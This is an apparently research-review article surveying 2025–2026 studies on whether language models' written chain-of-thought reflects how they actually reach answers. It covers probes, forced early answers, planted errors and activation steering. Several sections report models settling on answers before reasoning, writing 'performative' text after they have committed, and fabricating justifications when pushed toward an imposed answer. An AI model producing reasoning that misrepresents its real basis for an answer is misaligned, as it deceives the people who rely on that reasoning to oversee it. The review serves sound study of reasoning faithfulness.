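For the last prediction, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the question and the cut text. It is instructed not to solve the question, only to look for wording that leans toward an option and to reply "N/A" if there is none.

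When the probe and the forced answer both match the final choice while the reader still replies "N/A", the model already favours an answer that its text hasn't revealed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. The size of the gap between the reader and the other two methods depends partly on the reader's instructions to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

### Easy questions and hard ones

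On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

The researchers quantified this by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rises over the reasoning. Suppose the probe's accuracy goes from 0.85 to 0.95 between the start and the end, while the reader's goes from 0.40 to 0.90. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.50, so the gap is 0.40. A gap near zero means each stretch of text improves both predictions by about the same amount.

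| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the gap nearly disappears on the harder questions. For GPT-OSS it falls by only about half, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The probe is less reliable on these questions. It was trained on MMLU and applied unchanged to GPQA-Diamond, where it averaged 51% for GPT-OSS and 68% for R1. But the gap for forced answers, which need no probe, is also well above zero. The measure also compares only slopes, so it would be zero even if the probe were ahead of the reader by a large but constant amount.

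Two of R1's responses illustrate the difference. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, and the probe's confidence in one option was above 90% before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's output hardly changed. Another question asked what a print command would output in Python 3. The probe's top answer was the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 brought up a difference between the two versions, and the probe's top answer changed at that point.

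Larger models settled sooner. On MMLU, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the reasoning, was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, 64% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion, 73% at 32 billion and 88% for R1 itself, which has 671 billion. This fits the idea that difficulty depends on the model, since a larger one can recall more answers without working them out. However, the four smaller models were trained to imitate R1, so the last and largest increase could reflect the difference in training as well as size.

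### Second thoughts and early stopping

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". If the model has already settled on its answer, these phrases play no part in choosing it. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label every step at which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90% or more throughout. About one step in 50 received one of these labels in those responses, compared with one in 22 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were one in 19 and one in ten.

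Second thoughts were about half as common in the confident responses, which supports a weaker claim than the abstract's statement that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts. Their timing also didn't reliably follow shifts in the probe's output. In R1's MMLU responses, a reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as in stretches without one. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed with the length of the window.

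If later text adds little, a developer could stop the model once the probe is confident and use the probe's answer. For R1 on MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, where R1's reasoning looked genuine, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The abstract reports savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, so the figures depend on the threshold.

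### Three types of training

Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared models by training type, using multiple-choice questions that covered common sense, law-school admission tests, short mysteries and graduate-level science. They made each model answer before any reasoning, then checked whether its answer was different afterwards. The answer changed in 65% of cases for three models distilled from R1, 25% for three instruction-tuned models and 24% for two models trained with reinforcement learning.

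The accuracy figures for individual tasks cast doubt on the pattern these averages suggest, in which imitation makes a model rely on its reasoning and reinforcement learning doesn't. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after reasoning for four models of about 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Training | Common sense, before | after | Logic puzzles, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
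| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | instruction tuning | 87 | 86 | 34 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | reinforcement learning | 85 | 84 | 32 | 89 |
| QwQ-32B | reinforcement learning | 84 | 87 | 40 | 93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | distillation | 19 | 86 | 37 | 80 |

The common-sense questions have five options, so the distilled model's 19% is no better than guessing. Yet the instruction-tuned model, which has the same Qwen2.5 architecture, gets 87% without reasoning. The distilled model probably has much of the same knowledge but can't produce it when it has to answer immediately. Boppana and colleagues saw something similar in small distilled models, whose forced answers were less accurate than the probe. They suspect that ending the reasoning abruptly puts such models in a situation unlike any in their normal output. Some of the 65% may therefore reflect disruption from the test rather than the effect of reasoning.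 But the same distilled model scored 86% on reading comprehension both with and without reasoning, so the problem doesn't affect every task.

A low rate of change is just as ambiguous, because the reasoning may have had no effect or the first guesses may already have been right. On the common-sense questions, the two models trained with reinforcement learning started at about 85% accuracy and had little room to improve. On the logic puzzles they gained 57 and 53 points, so at least that share of their answers changed. Their average rate of change, 24%, combines tasks where reasoning changed few answers with one where it changed most of them. The instruction-tuned model also wrote out reasoning for the puzzles but gained only two points. The larger gains look like a benefit of reasoning training, although Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 also differ in their pretraining.

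Lewis-Lim and colleagues studied cases where the answer did not change by plotting confidence curves, which track the probability of the model's final answer from step to step. Movement in a curve means that the reasoning text affected the probabilities even if the answer stayed the same. Curves for instruction-tuned models were mostly flat but moved more on GPQA. Qwen3-32B's curves were similar, and QwQ-32B's moved more.

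The distilled models' curves rose, often sharply at the last step, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues infer that these models needed the whole text. Distilled models also started less certain. On the common-sense questions, the spread of their initial probabilities over the options averaged 0.59, on a scale where 0 is certainty and 1 is an even spread, compared with 0.14 and 0.13 for the other two types. But a jump at the last step could also occur because that step states the answer, which even a model that handles interruption badly could then repeat.

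The groups differ in more than the training method. The distilled models had no training on human preferences, and QwQ's full training process is not public. The researchers also sampled answers at random from the reasoning and distilled models but always took the most likely token from the instruction-tuned ones.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced one of these differences by pairing Qwen2.5-Instruct models with R1 distillations of the same architecture at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. They converted the internal state at each step into token probabilities instead of forcing an answer, and counted the model as committed once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. Because the method tracks the correct answer, it can't detect commitment to a wrong one.

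Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the internal signal and the text matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal had stabilized but the model was still writing. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

Distillation had no consistent effect on the agreement, which fell by 0.005 at 7 billion parameters, rose by 0.056 at 14 billion and fell by 0.106 at 32 billion. Most of the drop at 32 billion came from one benchmark. The kinds of mismatch also changed in the largest pair. Text written after the signal had stabilized fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, while confident contradictions between signal and text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. These results don't refute those of Lewis-Lim and colleagues, because they measure agreement in timing rather than reliance.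 But the sharp contrast between distilled and instruction-tuned models didn't appear when researchers compared models with the same architecture and let them finish undisturbed.

### The sentence where the answer settles

Averages over many responses can make a change look gradual when it is sudden in each one. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for the point of change within single responses. They gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B problems from MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They cut each response off after every sentence and made the model answer at that point.

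The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in the model's confidence, p_i − p_(i−1), where p_i is the confidence after i sentences. Suppose confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning and 0.12, 0.15, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 after each of the first five sentences. The increases are 0.02, 0.03, 0.73, 0.02 and 0.01, so the boundary is the third sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's responses to MATH-500, confidence usually rose in a single jump, with the largest increase typically 4.6 times the second largest.

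Gemma 4's jump often came after 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b's after 43% to 68%. Because CIR depends on when the jump comes, a jump of the same size would give Gemma 4 a lower score than gpt-oss-20b, even if both models needed their reasoning equally.

Scalena and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's immediate answer was wrong and reasoning raised the model's confidence by at least 0.5. Their figures therefore describe cases where reasoning mattered, and don't measure how often it has no effect from the first sentence. The filter may also explain part of a disagreement with Boppana and colleagues. Scalena and colleagues found that model family influenced the timing more than question difficulty did, but they had removed the questions a model could answer immediately, which are the ones that make reasoning on MMLU look performative.

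They tested the two sides of the boundary by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by up to five in either direction. In one condition, they changed numbers before the boundary and deleted everything after it. In the other, they changed only numbers after the boundary and kept everything before it. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With half the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

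The earlier text clearly matters more, but the researchers' conclusion that the later text has "little to no" influence goes too far, because changing the later text at the higher dose altered the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison is also uneven, since a model can return to the intact earlier derivation when only the later text is altered, but has no intact derivation to use when the earlier text is altered. The earlier text also includes the sentence where the answer settled. If that sentence states the result, the model may just copy a changed number.

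Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about equally common at the start of sentences before and after the boundary. Boppana and colleagues found that R1's responses contained fewer second thoughts when the model was confident, but they compared whole responses, not parts of the same response. Both findings could hold, because a response to a hard question could contain more second thoughts than one to an easy question and still contain as many after the answer has settled as before.

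Stopping at the boundary saved up to 55% of the tokens but lowered accuracy. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe on MATH-500 to recognize when an answer was final. For gpt-oss-20b, stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy, while waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, stopping early saved 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. They also warn that the text after the boundary, which some newer training methods try to remove, may have uses that a forced answer doesn't measure, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for later questions.

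### Answers that precede the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) deals more closely with the kind of response that Scalena and colleagues excluded, in which the model may already have its answer before it writes the first sentence. Cox and colleagues gave five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a statement about sport is plausible.

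They recorded the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. To get a direction, they subtracted the average activation for questions the model ended up answering "no" from the average for those it ended up answering "yes". They then scored each new question by how closely its activation aligned with that direction. AUC is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5. Outside logical deduction, AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy most, AUC was between 0.69 and 0.88.

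To test whether the direction affects the answer, they added multiples of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the model's reasoning changed to fit the imposed answer. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi shooting a free throw to be implausible, but when pushed toward "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. Sometimes the answer contradicted the reasoning instead. One model repeated the premise that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

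In many of the flipped responses, the conclusion didn't follow from the premises. A language model reclassified 200 of these responses and found invented premises alone in 41, true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow in 35, and both faults in 122. The push also acted on the answer tokens, so, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, it may have changed some answers directly rather than through an early commitment.

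A model can settle on an answer before it reasons and still change that answer if the reasoning is misleading. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronism questions, the ellipsis changed between 2% and 14% of answers, while misleading reasoning changed between 52% and 78%.

GPT-OSS 20B was the only model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Its answers were less predictable before the reasoning than the other models' on every task except anachronisms, and pushing along the direction changed hardly any of them. Cox and colleagues suggest that its answers may depend more on the written tokens, because reinforcement learning optimizes those tokens for getting the answer right. But this is only one model, and it may simply be harder to steer, since pushes in unrelated directions also had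 little effect on it.

### When a readable answer is not a decision

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, object that a probe can succeed without detecting a decision. Just before a model writes a candidate's name, its internal state must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe placed there may detect the next word, and if that word is also the final answer, the model will seem to have committed to it early.

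They separated the two possibilities with synthetic puzzles that have several candidate answers. They trained two probes of the same design at the token just before a model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe predicted the next name, and the other predicted the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the second 22.1% (chance was 18.6%). Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. Probes could read the final answer only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, their accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before.

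The puzzles are a poor test of early commitment, though, because the models were unlikely to know the answers early. Llama scored at chance when it had to answer directly, and a probe on Qwen3.5-4B found no sign of the answer at the end of the prompt. A model that works out the answer in writing should produce this result. The experiment shows that an answer probe can respond to an upcoming word, but it doesn't show that the probes in earlier studies did so.

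Han and colleagues then tested the objection on MMLU with the kind of probe Boppana and colleagues had used, and this time the final answer was easier to predict than the next option mentioned. At points in Qwen3-8B's reasoning where the two differed, the probe for the final answer beat the baseline of always choosing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next mention beat it by 23. Even before the text had mentioned any option, the final answer was readable by a margin of 40 points. An upcoming mention can't account for these results. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice rather than solving the question.

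Other attempts were less conclusive. In a 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, a probe could barely recover the final answer a quarter of the way through the reasoning (29% against a baseline of 27%), but it was given only the last 64 tokens and one of its controls failed. The researchers also tried to vary model and task separately to find out why the order reversed, but they couldn't complete the comparison because the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably on the puzzles.

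The objection is weak against the results of Cox and colleagues, who measured at a point where the next words begin an explanation and don't name an answer. It also doesn't apply to forced answering, since there the model produces the answer. Scalena and colleagues point out a related limit of forced answering, which is that it shows the answer a model would give if it had to stop, when it might otherwise have kept reasoning. In the Python example, R1's probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that the model later abandoned, 38 steps into its reasoning.

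## Altering the reasoning and watching the answer

Early-answer tests leave the text as the model wrote it and measure when the answer stops changing. To learn whether different text would have led to a different answer, researchers have to change the text. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by inserting a mistake into one sentence. Studies from 2026 have refined the method and found several ways it can mislead.

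### One altered step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Renee Jia and Di Mu start with questions that a model answered correctly in at least three written steps. They change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue from there. They don't ask for the answer in a separate turn, because that would encourage the model to solve the question again from scratch.

Two of the seven kinds of change are numerical, substituting a different number or operator. The other five are verbal, such as ruling out the right option or confidently asserting that a wrong one is right. Each change comes a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the text.

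In one example, someone with five apples buys three more, and the original step gives a total of 5 + 3 = 8. In the altered step, she buys seven, for a total of 12. If the model continues "So she has 8 apples total", Jia and Mu call this silent bypass. If it writes "Wait, the problem says she buys 3, not 7" and returns to 8, they call it self-correction. If it writes "She now has 12 apples", the error has propagated. Silent bypass and self-correction both produce the right answer, so telling them apart requires a judgement about the wording.

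The researchers tested Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They sorted 21,238 continuations, mostly with simple rules and a language model as judge.

| | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before alteration | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Error propagation | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
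| Self-correction | 1.6% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Silent bypass | 94.5% | 41.5% | 37.4% |

Gemma followed the planted error more often on the benchmarks where it was less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was less accurate than Gemma on all three benchmarks and followed the error more often on each, at rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%.

### Separating difficulty from the type of change

The first round of tests used only numerical changes on GSM8K and only verbal ones on the other two benchmarks, so the low rate on GSM8K could have come from the type of change. Jia and Mu added the missing combinations, using multistep arithmetic from BBH as the hard task. The table gives the share of errors that propagated.

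| Type of change | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Propagation was higher on the hard task for both types of change, by 61 points for numerical changes but only 12 for verbal ones. On two other BBH tasks, boolean expressions and counting objects, numerical changes did slightly less damage than verbal ones. An altered number evidently matters most when the answer depends on a calculation with it. The size of the alteration made little difference on multistep arithmetic, where adding one to a number caused 68.1% propagation, and doubling it and adding three caused 64.5%.

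In Jia and Mu's regression on all the results, difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and type of change for 0.8%. These figures overstate how well the regression separates the two, because its hardest level contains only numerical changes. Comparisons within one type of change are better evidence. Each of the five verbal changes propagated 12 to 24 percentage points more often on BBH than on MMLU. Across MMLU subjects, which share a format, propagation ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts.

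The figure for BBH is probably too high. Two people reread a sample of continuations and found that the scoring software had sometimes marked right answers as wrong, usually because it had picked out a stray letter "A". In a small random sample, they found a propagation rate of 24% on BBH, compared with 44% under the original labels. This was still higher than the rates on MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

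The gradient may also reflect the model's uncertainty as well as how much reasoning a question required. Questions about global facts test recall, yet they had the highest propagation rate in MMLU. A model that is uncertain of a fact may follow a confident false statement even if it could have answered without written reasoning. Confident assertions of a wrong answer propagated most often, in 36.8% of cases, compared with 19.3% for contradicted premises. Propagation therefore shows that wrong text affects a model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model needs the text to answer correctly.

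### When the answer survives

The split between silent bypass and self-correction depends heavily on the judge's instructions. In one case, the altered step gave the value of "not(True)" as true. Gemma then calculated with the correct value, false, without commenting on the error. Under the original instructions, the judge counted this as self-correction because Gemma had used the right value, but under stricter instructions it counted as bypass because nothing in the text responded to the error. Across four versions of the instructions, the share of bypass among surviving answers ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

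The two human readers labelled 500 continuations, a sample weighted toward disputed cases. They always agreed on whether an error had propagated, but they changed 86 of the 119 original self-correction labels to bypass. The self-correction rates in the first table are therefore too high by the study's own definition.

Even when the label "silent bypass" is correct, it describes only the wording of the continuation, which can be identical in two different cases. The model may have already had the answer and made no use of its written reasoning, including the altered step. Or it may have been checking that reasoning, detected the mistake and continued with the right value.

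Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found signs of such checking. They had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution up to a false calculation, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let reasoning models continue. On GSM8K problems, three R1 distillations with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right final answer without correcting the error in their reasoning in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. In one response from the largest model, the reasoning reached $20, but the final answer was the correct $18. Qwen3-4B openly corrected errors much more often, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500.

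These recoveries also occurred on newly written problems, so memorized answers can't easily explain them. The pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question, so the recoveries didn't depend on solving it again from the prompt. A model that can't see the question has to get its information from the reasoning, which usually repeats the problem's numbers. Its answer can then be correct despite an error in the reasoning and still depend on that reasoning. R1 distillations also tend to write out a solution after they finish reasoning, which gives them another chance to do the calculation.

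Phan and colleagues then compared the models' activations with and without a planted error as the models wrote final answers, and took the average difference as a direction. Adding this direction made the models better at finding mistakes in other solutions, and subtracting it made them worse. This supports an internal error signal, but such a signal doesn't always lead to a correction. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished right from wrong reasoning with an AUC of 0.95, and 0.79 at the first step. A classifier given only the text reached 0.59. The models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as in correct reasoning, and the researchers could not use the signal to repair the errors.

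### A distilled model that propagates fewer errors

Jia and Mu repeated their test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Errors propagated in 2.7% of cases on MMLU and 16.8% on BBH, far less often than in Gemma or Llama. The rate on GSM8K was 5.1%, slightly above Gemma's. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which they think taught the model to check itself.

DeepSeek did not train this model with reinforcement learning, so that attribution is wrong. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B for two to three passes over the samples it curated with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* also contrasts the distilled family with reinforcement learning on smaller models. If training caused the lower propagation, the direct cause was supervised imitation.

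Reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly, through the content of the samples. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its responses. R1 kept this style of reasoning, and a student model trained to reproduce R1's text could learn to check its reasoning without being rewarded for right answers.

The comparison can't establish that imitation was responsible either. Jia and Mu altered the numbered steps that the distilled model wrote after it had finished its reasoning, so unlike Gemma and Llama, it had already worked through the problem once. Jia and Mu also kept only responses with at least four such steps, which left 1,603 continuations. Before any alteration, the model solved 38.5% of GSM8K, compared with its published accuracy of about 85%. Jia and Mu always took the most likely next token, which DeepSeek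 says makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more. The distilled model's mathematical starting point also differs from those of Gemma and Llama.

The evidence for a habit of open self-correction is also mixed. Jia and Mu found rates of 10.9% to 46.0% across the three benchmarks, but they gave the judge the same instructions that led it to overcount self-corrections in Gemma. Phan and colleagues planted errors in the reasoning of larger models from the same family and rarely saw an open correction on GSM8K.

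### When the last line states the answer

In another common design, the researcher gives the model a complete text with one part altered and asks for the answer. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that these tests often measure where the answer appears in the text rather than where the reasoning takes place.

The GSM8K solutions in these tests end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided them into thirds and corrupted one third at a time. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answered 97% of problems correctly with the intact solution and 6% with only the question. Corrupting the first or middle third made almost no difference, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%. The last third also contains the stated answer, so this drop may not mean that the last reasoning steps matter most.

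Garcia then removed the answer line and left the rest of the solution in place. Accuracy was 96% when the remaining text was intact. Corrupting the last third now lowered accuracy by 4 points instead of 76, and the largest drop, about 6 points, came from corrupting the middle.

A further experiment combined right and wrong reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

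| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | Correct | 95 | 99 |
| Correct | Wrong | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 5 |

The answer line has the larger effect, but when that line is wrong, correct reasoning still raises accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger one.

Among Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models, larger ones were less likely to follow a wrong answer placed at the end of correct reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model followed it in 59% of cases, the 14-billion model in 6% and the 32-billion model in 1%. The 7-billion model followed a stronger version of the wrong ending every time. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a heading before the question, that model followed it in only 2% of cases.

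Among other 7-billion-parameter models, the pretrained Qwen2.5 model followed the wrong line in 90% of cases, so instruction tuning can't be the source of the tendency. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B followed it in 98%, although it had seemed very resistant to errors in Jia and Mu's test, where it wrote its own ending. Its resistance evidently doesn't extend to a finished text with a wrong conclusion.

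Qwen2.5-3B still worked out its answers as it wrote its own solutions. When Garcia stopped it early, it answered 2% of problems correctly after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. Once a text is complete, however, a model can read the result from a single line, which also fits the finding of He and colleagues that shuffling finished sentences does little harm.

Garcia concludes that earlier corruption studies may have mistaken the location of the answer for the location of the reasoning. This is a strong objection to any study that alters part of a finished text and treats the most sensitive part as the most important step. Garcia presents the experiment on thirds as a replication of Lanham and colleagues' work, but their test with planted mistakes is less vulnerable to the objection because the model continues from the error and writes its own conclusion, as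 it does in Jia and Mu's test.

Even so, some of Jia and Mu's alterations bring the problem back by inserting an explicit wrong answer. When they tried verbal changes on Llama with GSM8K problems, 97.7% of the continuations were empty because Llama treated the planted statement as the final answer and stopped. Jia and Mu left this result out of their headline figures.

Garcia recommends checking that the model does much better with the text than with the question alone, recording where the text states the answer, and altering each part of the text in turn. Repeating the test without the answer line would then expose the confound, but replacing that line can itself change the model's answers. One replacement sentence led Qwen2.5-7B to put a minus sign on 94 of 100 answers, and a more neutral one still reduced its accuracy on intact texts from 61% to 27%. Garcia therefore also looked at the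 76 problems that the model solved in both formats. For these, corrupting the last third of the text lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it.

### Where an error does the most damage

In Jia and Mu's test, early errors propagated most often. Errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning propagated 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% at the middle and 22.5% at three quarters. One likely reason is that more correct results come before a late error.

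Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, report a different pattern. They also altered one step and deleted the rest, but they measured the model's confidence immediately, without letting it write further steps. Their measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. The score of a step is

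score = 100 × (margin with intact text − margin after alteration) / |margin with intact text|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If the model comes to prefer a wrong answer by 1, the score is 125. A negative score means the alteration made the model more confident in the right answer.

Ye and colleagues define the "reasoning horizon" as the step with the highest average score, excluding the first step. They place it 70% to 85% of the way through the text and conclude that later steps contribute little or do harm. They tested three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, on nested brackets (Dyck-n) and on deductions about invented categories (PrOntoQA).

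| Task | Steps in text | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | step 6 | step 5 | step 6 |
| Dyck-n | 12 | step 11 | step 11 | step 9 |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | step 16 | step 16 | step 11 |

Only three of these nine horizons fall within the stated range. In two cases the horizon is the last step, so there is no later text to lose influence. The definition also guarantees a horizon, because every series of scores has a highest value and the scores after it are lower. The important measure is how far the scores fall, and for DeepSeek-Coder on GSM8K they fell to nearly zero.

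As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a late step may score low because the model makes little use of it or because the earlier steps were already enough. On PrOntoQA, Gemma was right 99% of the time but had an average score of −52.5, which they interpret as reasoning that distracts the model from an answer it already has. But either altering the step or deleting the text after it could have raised the model's confidence.

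In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) estimated the causal effect of individual steps in reasoning models' long texts on the answer. Many steps had almost no effect, including some in which the model appeared to check its work. Later steps had more effect on average, but influential steps alternated with ineffective ones throughout the text, so there doesn't seem to be a single point where influence ends.

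Scalena and colleagues did find such a point within individual responses, and for Gemma 4 it often came in the first quarter of the text. The type of text probably explains much of the difference. Ye and colleagues used 8 to 16 short steps in a fixed format, and the task required nearly all of them. A reasoning model can state its result and then continue for pages, so the share of text that matters depends on how much the model writes after it has the answer.

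### Answers that bypass the text

Researchers can also leave the words unchanged and alter what the model computes from them. In *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the same question with and without reasoning. They then replaced the internal states at the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning. If the answer's log-probability barely changes, the model may be getting the answer without using the reasoning.

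Replacing internal states at any token can disrupt a model, so as a control they also replaced the states at an equal number of other tokens. Their score is the drop for the reasoning tokens minus the drop for the control tokens, divided by the sum of the two drops, with negative values set to zero. For example, drops of 3 and 1 give a score of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of zero would indicate that the model bypasses its reasoning completely.

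Both factual questions scored 0. Three arithmetic problems scored 0, 0.08 and 0.13, and three logic problems scored 0, 0.37 and 0.56. The paper concludes that bypass is the dominant pattern, but eight prompts and one very small model can't support that. A score of zero can also mean that the control tokens were at least as sensitive as the reasoning tokens, which seems to have affected two of the four zeros. The scores are averages over layers, and the arithmetic problems that scored 0.08 and 0.13 both reached the maximum of 1 in some layers. Before any replacement, the model gave each reference answer a probability below five in a million, so the test tracked wordings the model would almost never have produced.

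Better evidence of bypass comes from cases where the written reasoning contradicts the answer. Li and colleagues describe a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option, 1.58 m/s, a probability of at least 0.89 at each of 15 steps. The model's written calculation can't have been the source of this preference, because it arrived at 0.5 m/s, and the model then wrote that its solution matched none of the choices.

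A model can also decide on an action before it writes its reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, and in some cases it succeeded before the model had written anything. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. The reasoning then often justified the new decision, much as in the experiments of Cox and colleagues. These results show that an early internal state can shape both the text and the decision, but they don't rule out that the text has its own influence. Testing that would require changing the text while holding the internal state fixed.

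### What each alteration can establish

What a changed or unchanged answer means depends on what the researcher altered.

| Alteration | If the answer changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Change one step and let the model continue | The wrong text constrained what the model wrote next. It may still have been able to answer without any text. | The model may have ignored the error, corrected it silently or recalculated from other parts of the text. |
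| Corrupt part of a finished text | The model used that part, perhaps only to copy a stated answer. | The rest of the text may contain the same information. |
| Remove or replace the whole text | The model needed the content, unless the unusual input itself disrupted it. | The model could answer without the text, but may still follow it when it is present. |
| Replace internal states at the reasoning tokens | The answer depended on those states, if the control tokens mattered less. | The information may have taken another route, or the control may have been just as disruptive. |

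A difference between two models on these tests is evidence about training only if the models started from the same weights and were given the same test. Gemma, Llama and the R1 distillation did not meet both conditions. Experiments that train one starting model in several ways and then replace the resulting models' reasoning at random come closer to meeting them.

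## Training that rewards only the right answer

In theory, outcome reward makes a model rely on its reasoning only as far as the reasoning raises accuracy. Yu and colleagues used their CIR and SR scores to test a model on forty tasks before and after such training, and found that it relied less on its reasoning afterwards in almost half of the tasks. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, had viewed the same kind of training more favourably. Like Yu and colleagues, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO, but they measured something different.

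### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not been trained to write out its reasoning before answering. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than a hundred kinds of puzzle, including small sudokus, ciphers, equations and matrix rotations. Each kind has a program that scores answers from 0 to 1. The researchers left out tasks that the model already did well or never solved, because training could teach it little there. For each remaining task, they ran GRPO on 20,000 examples, with eight responses per question and at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

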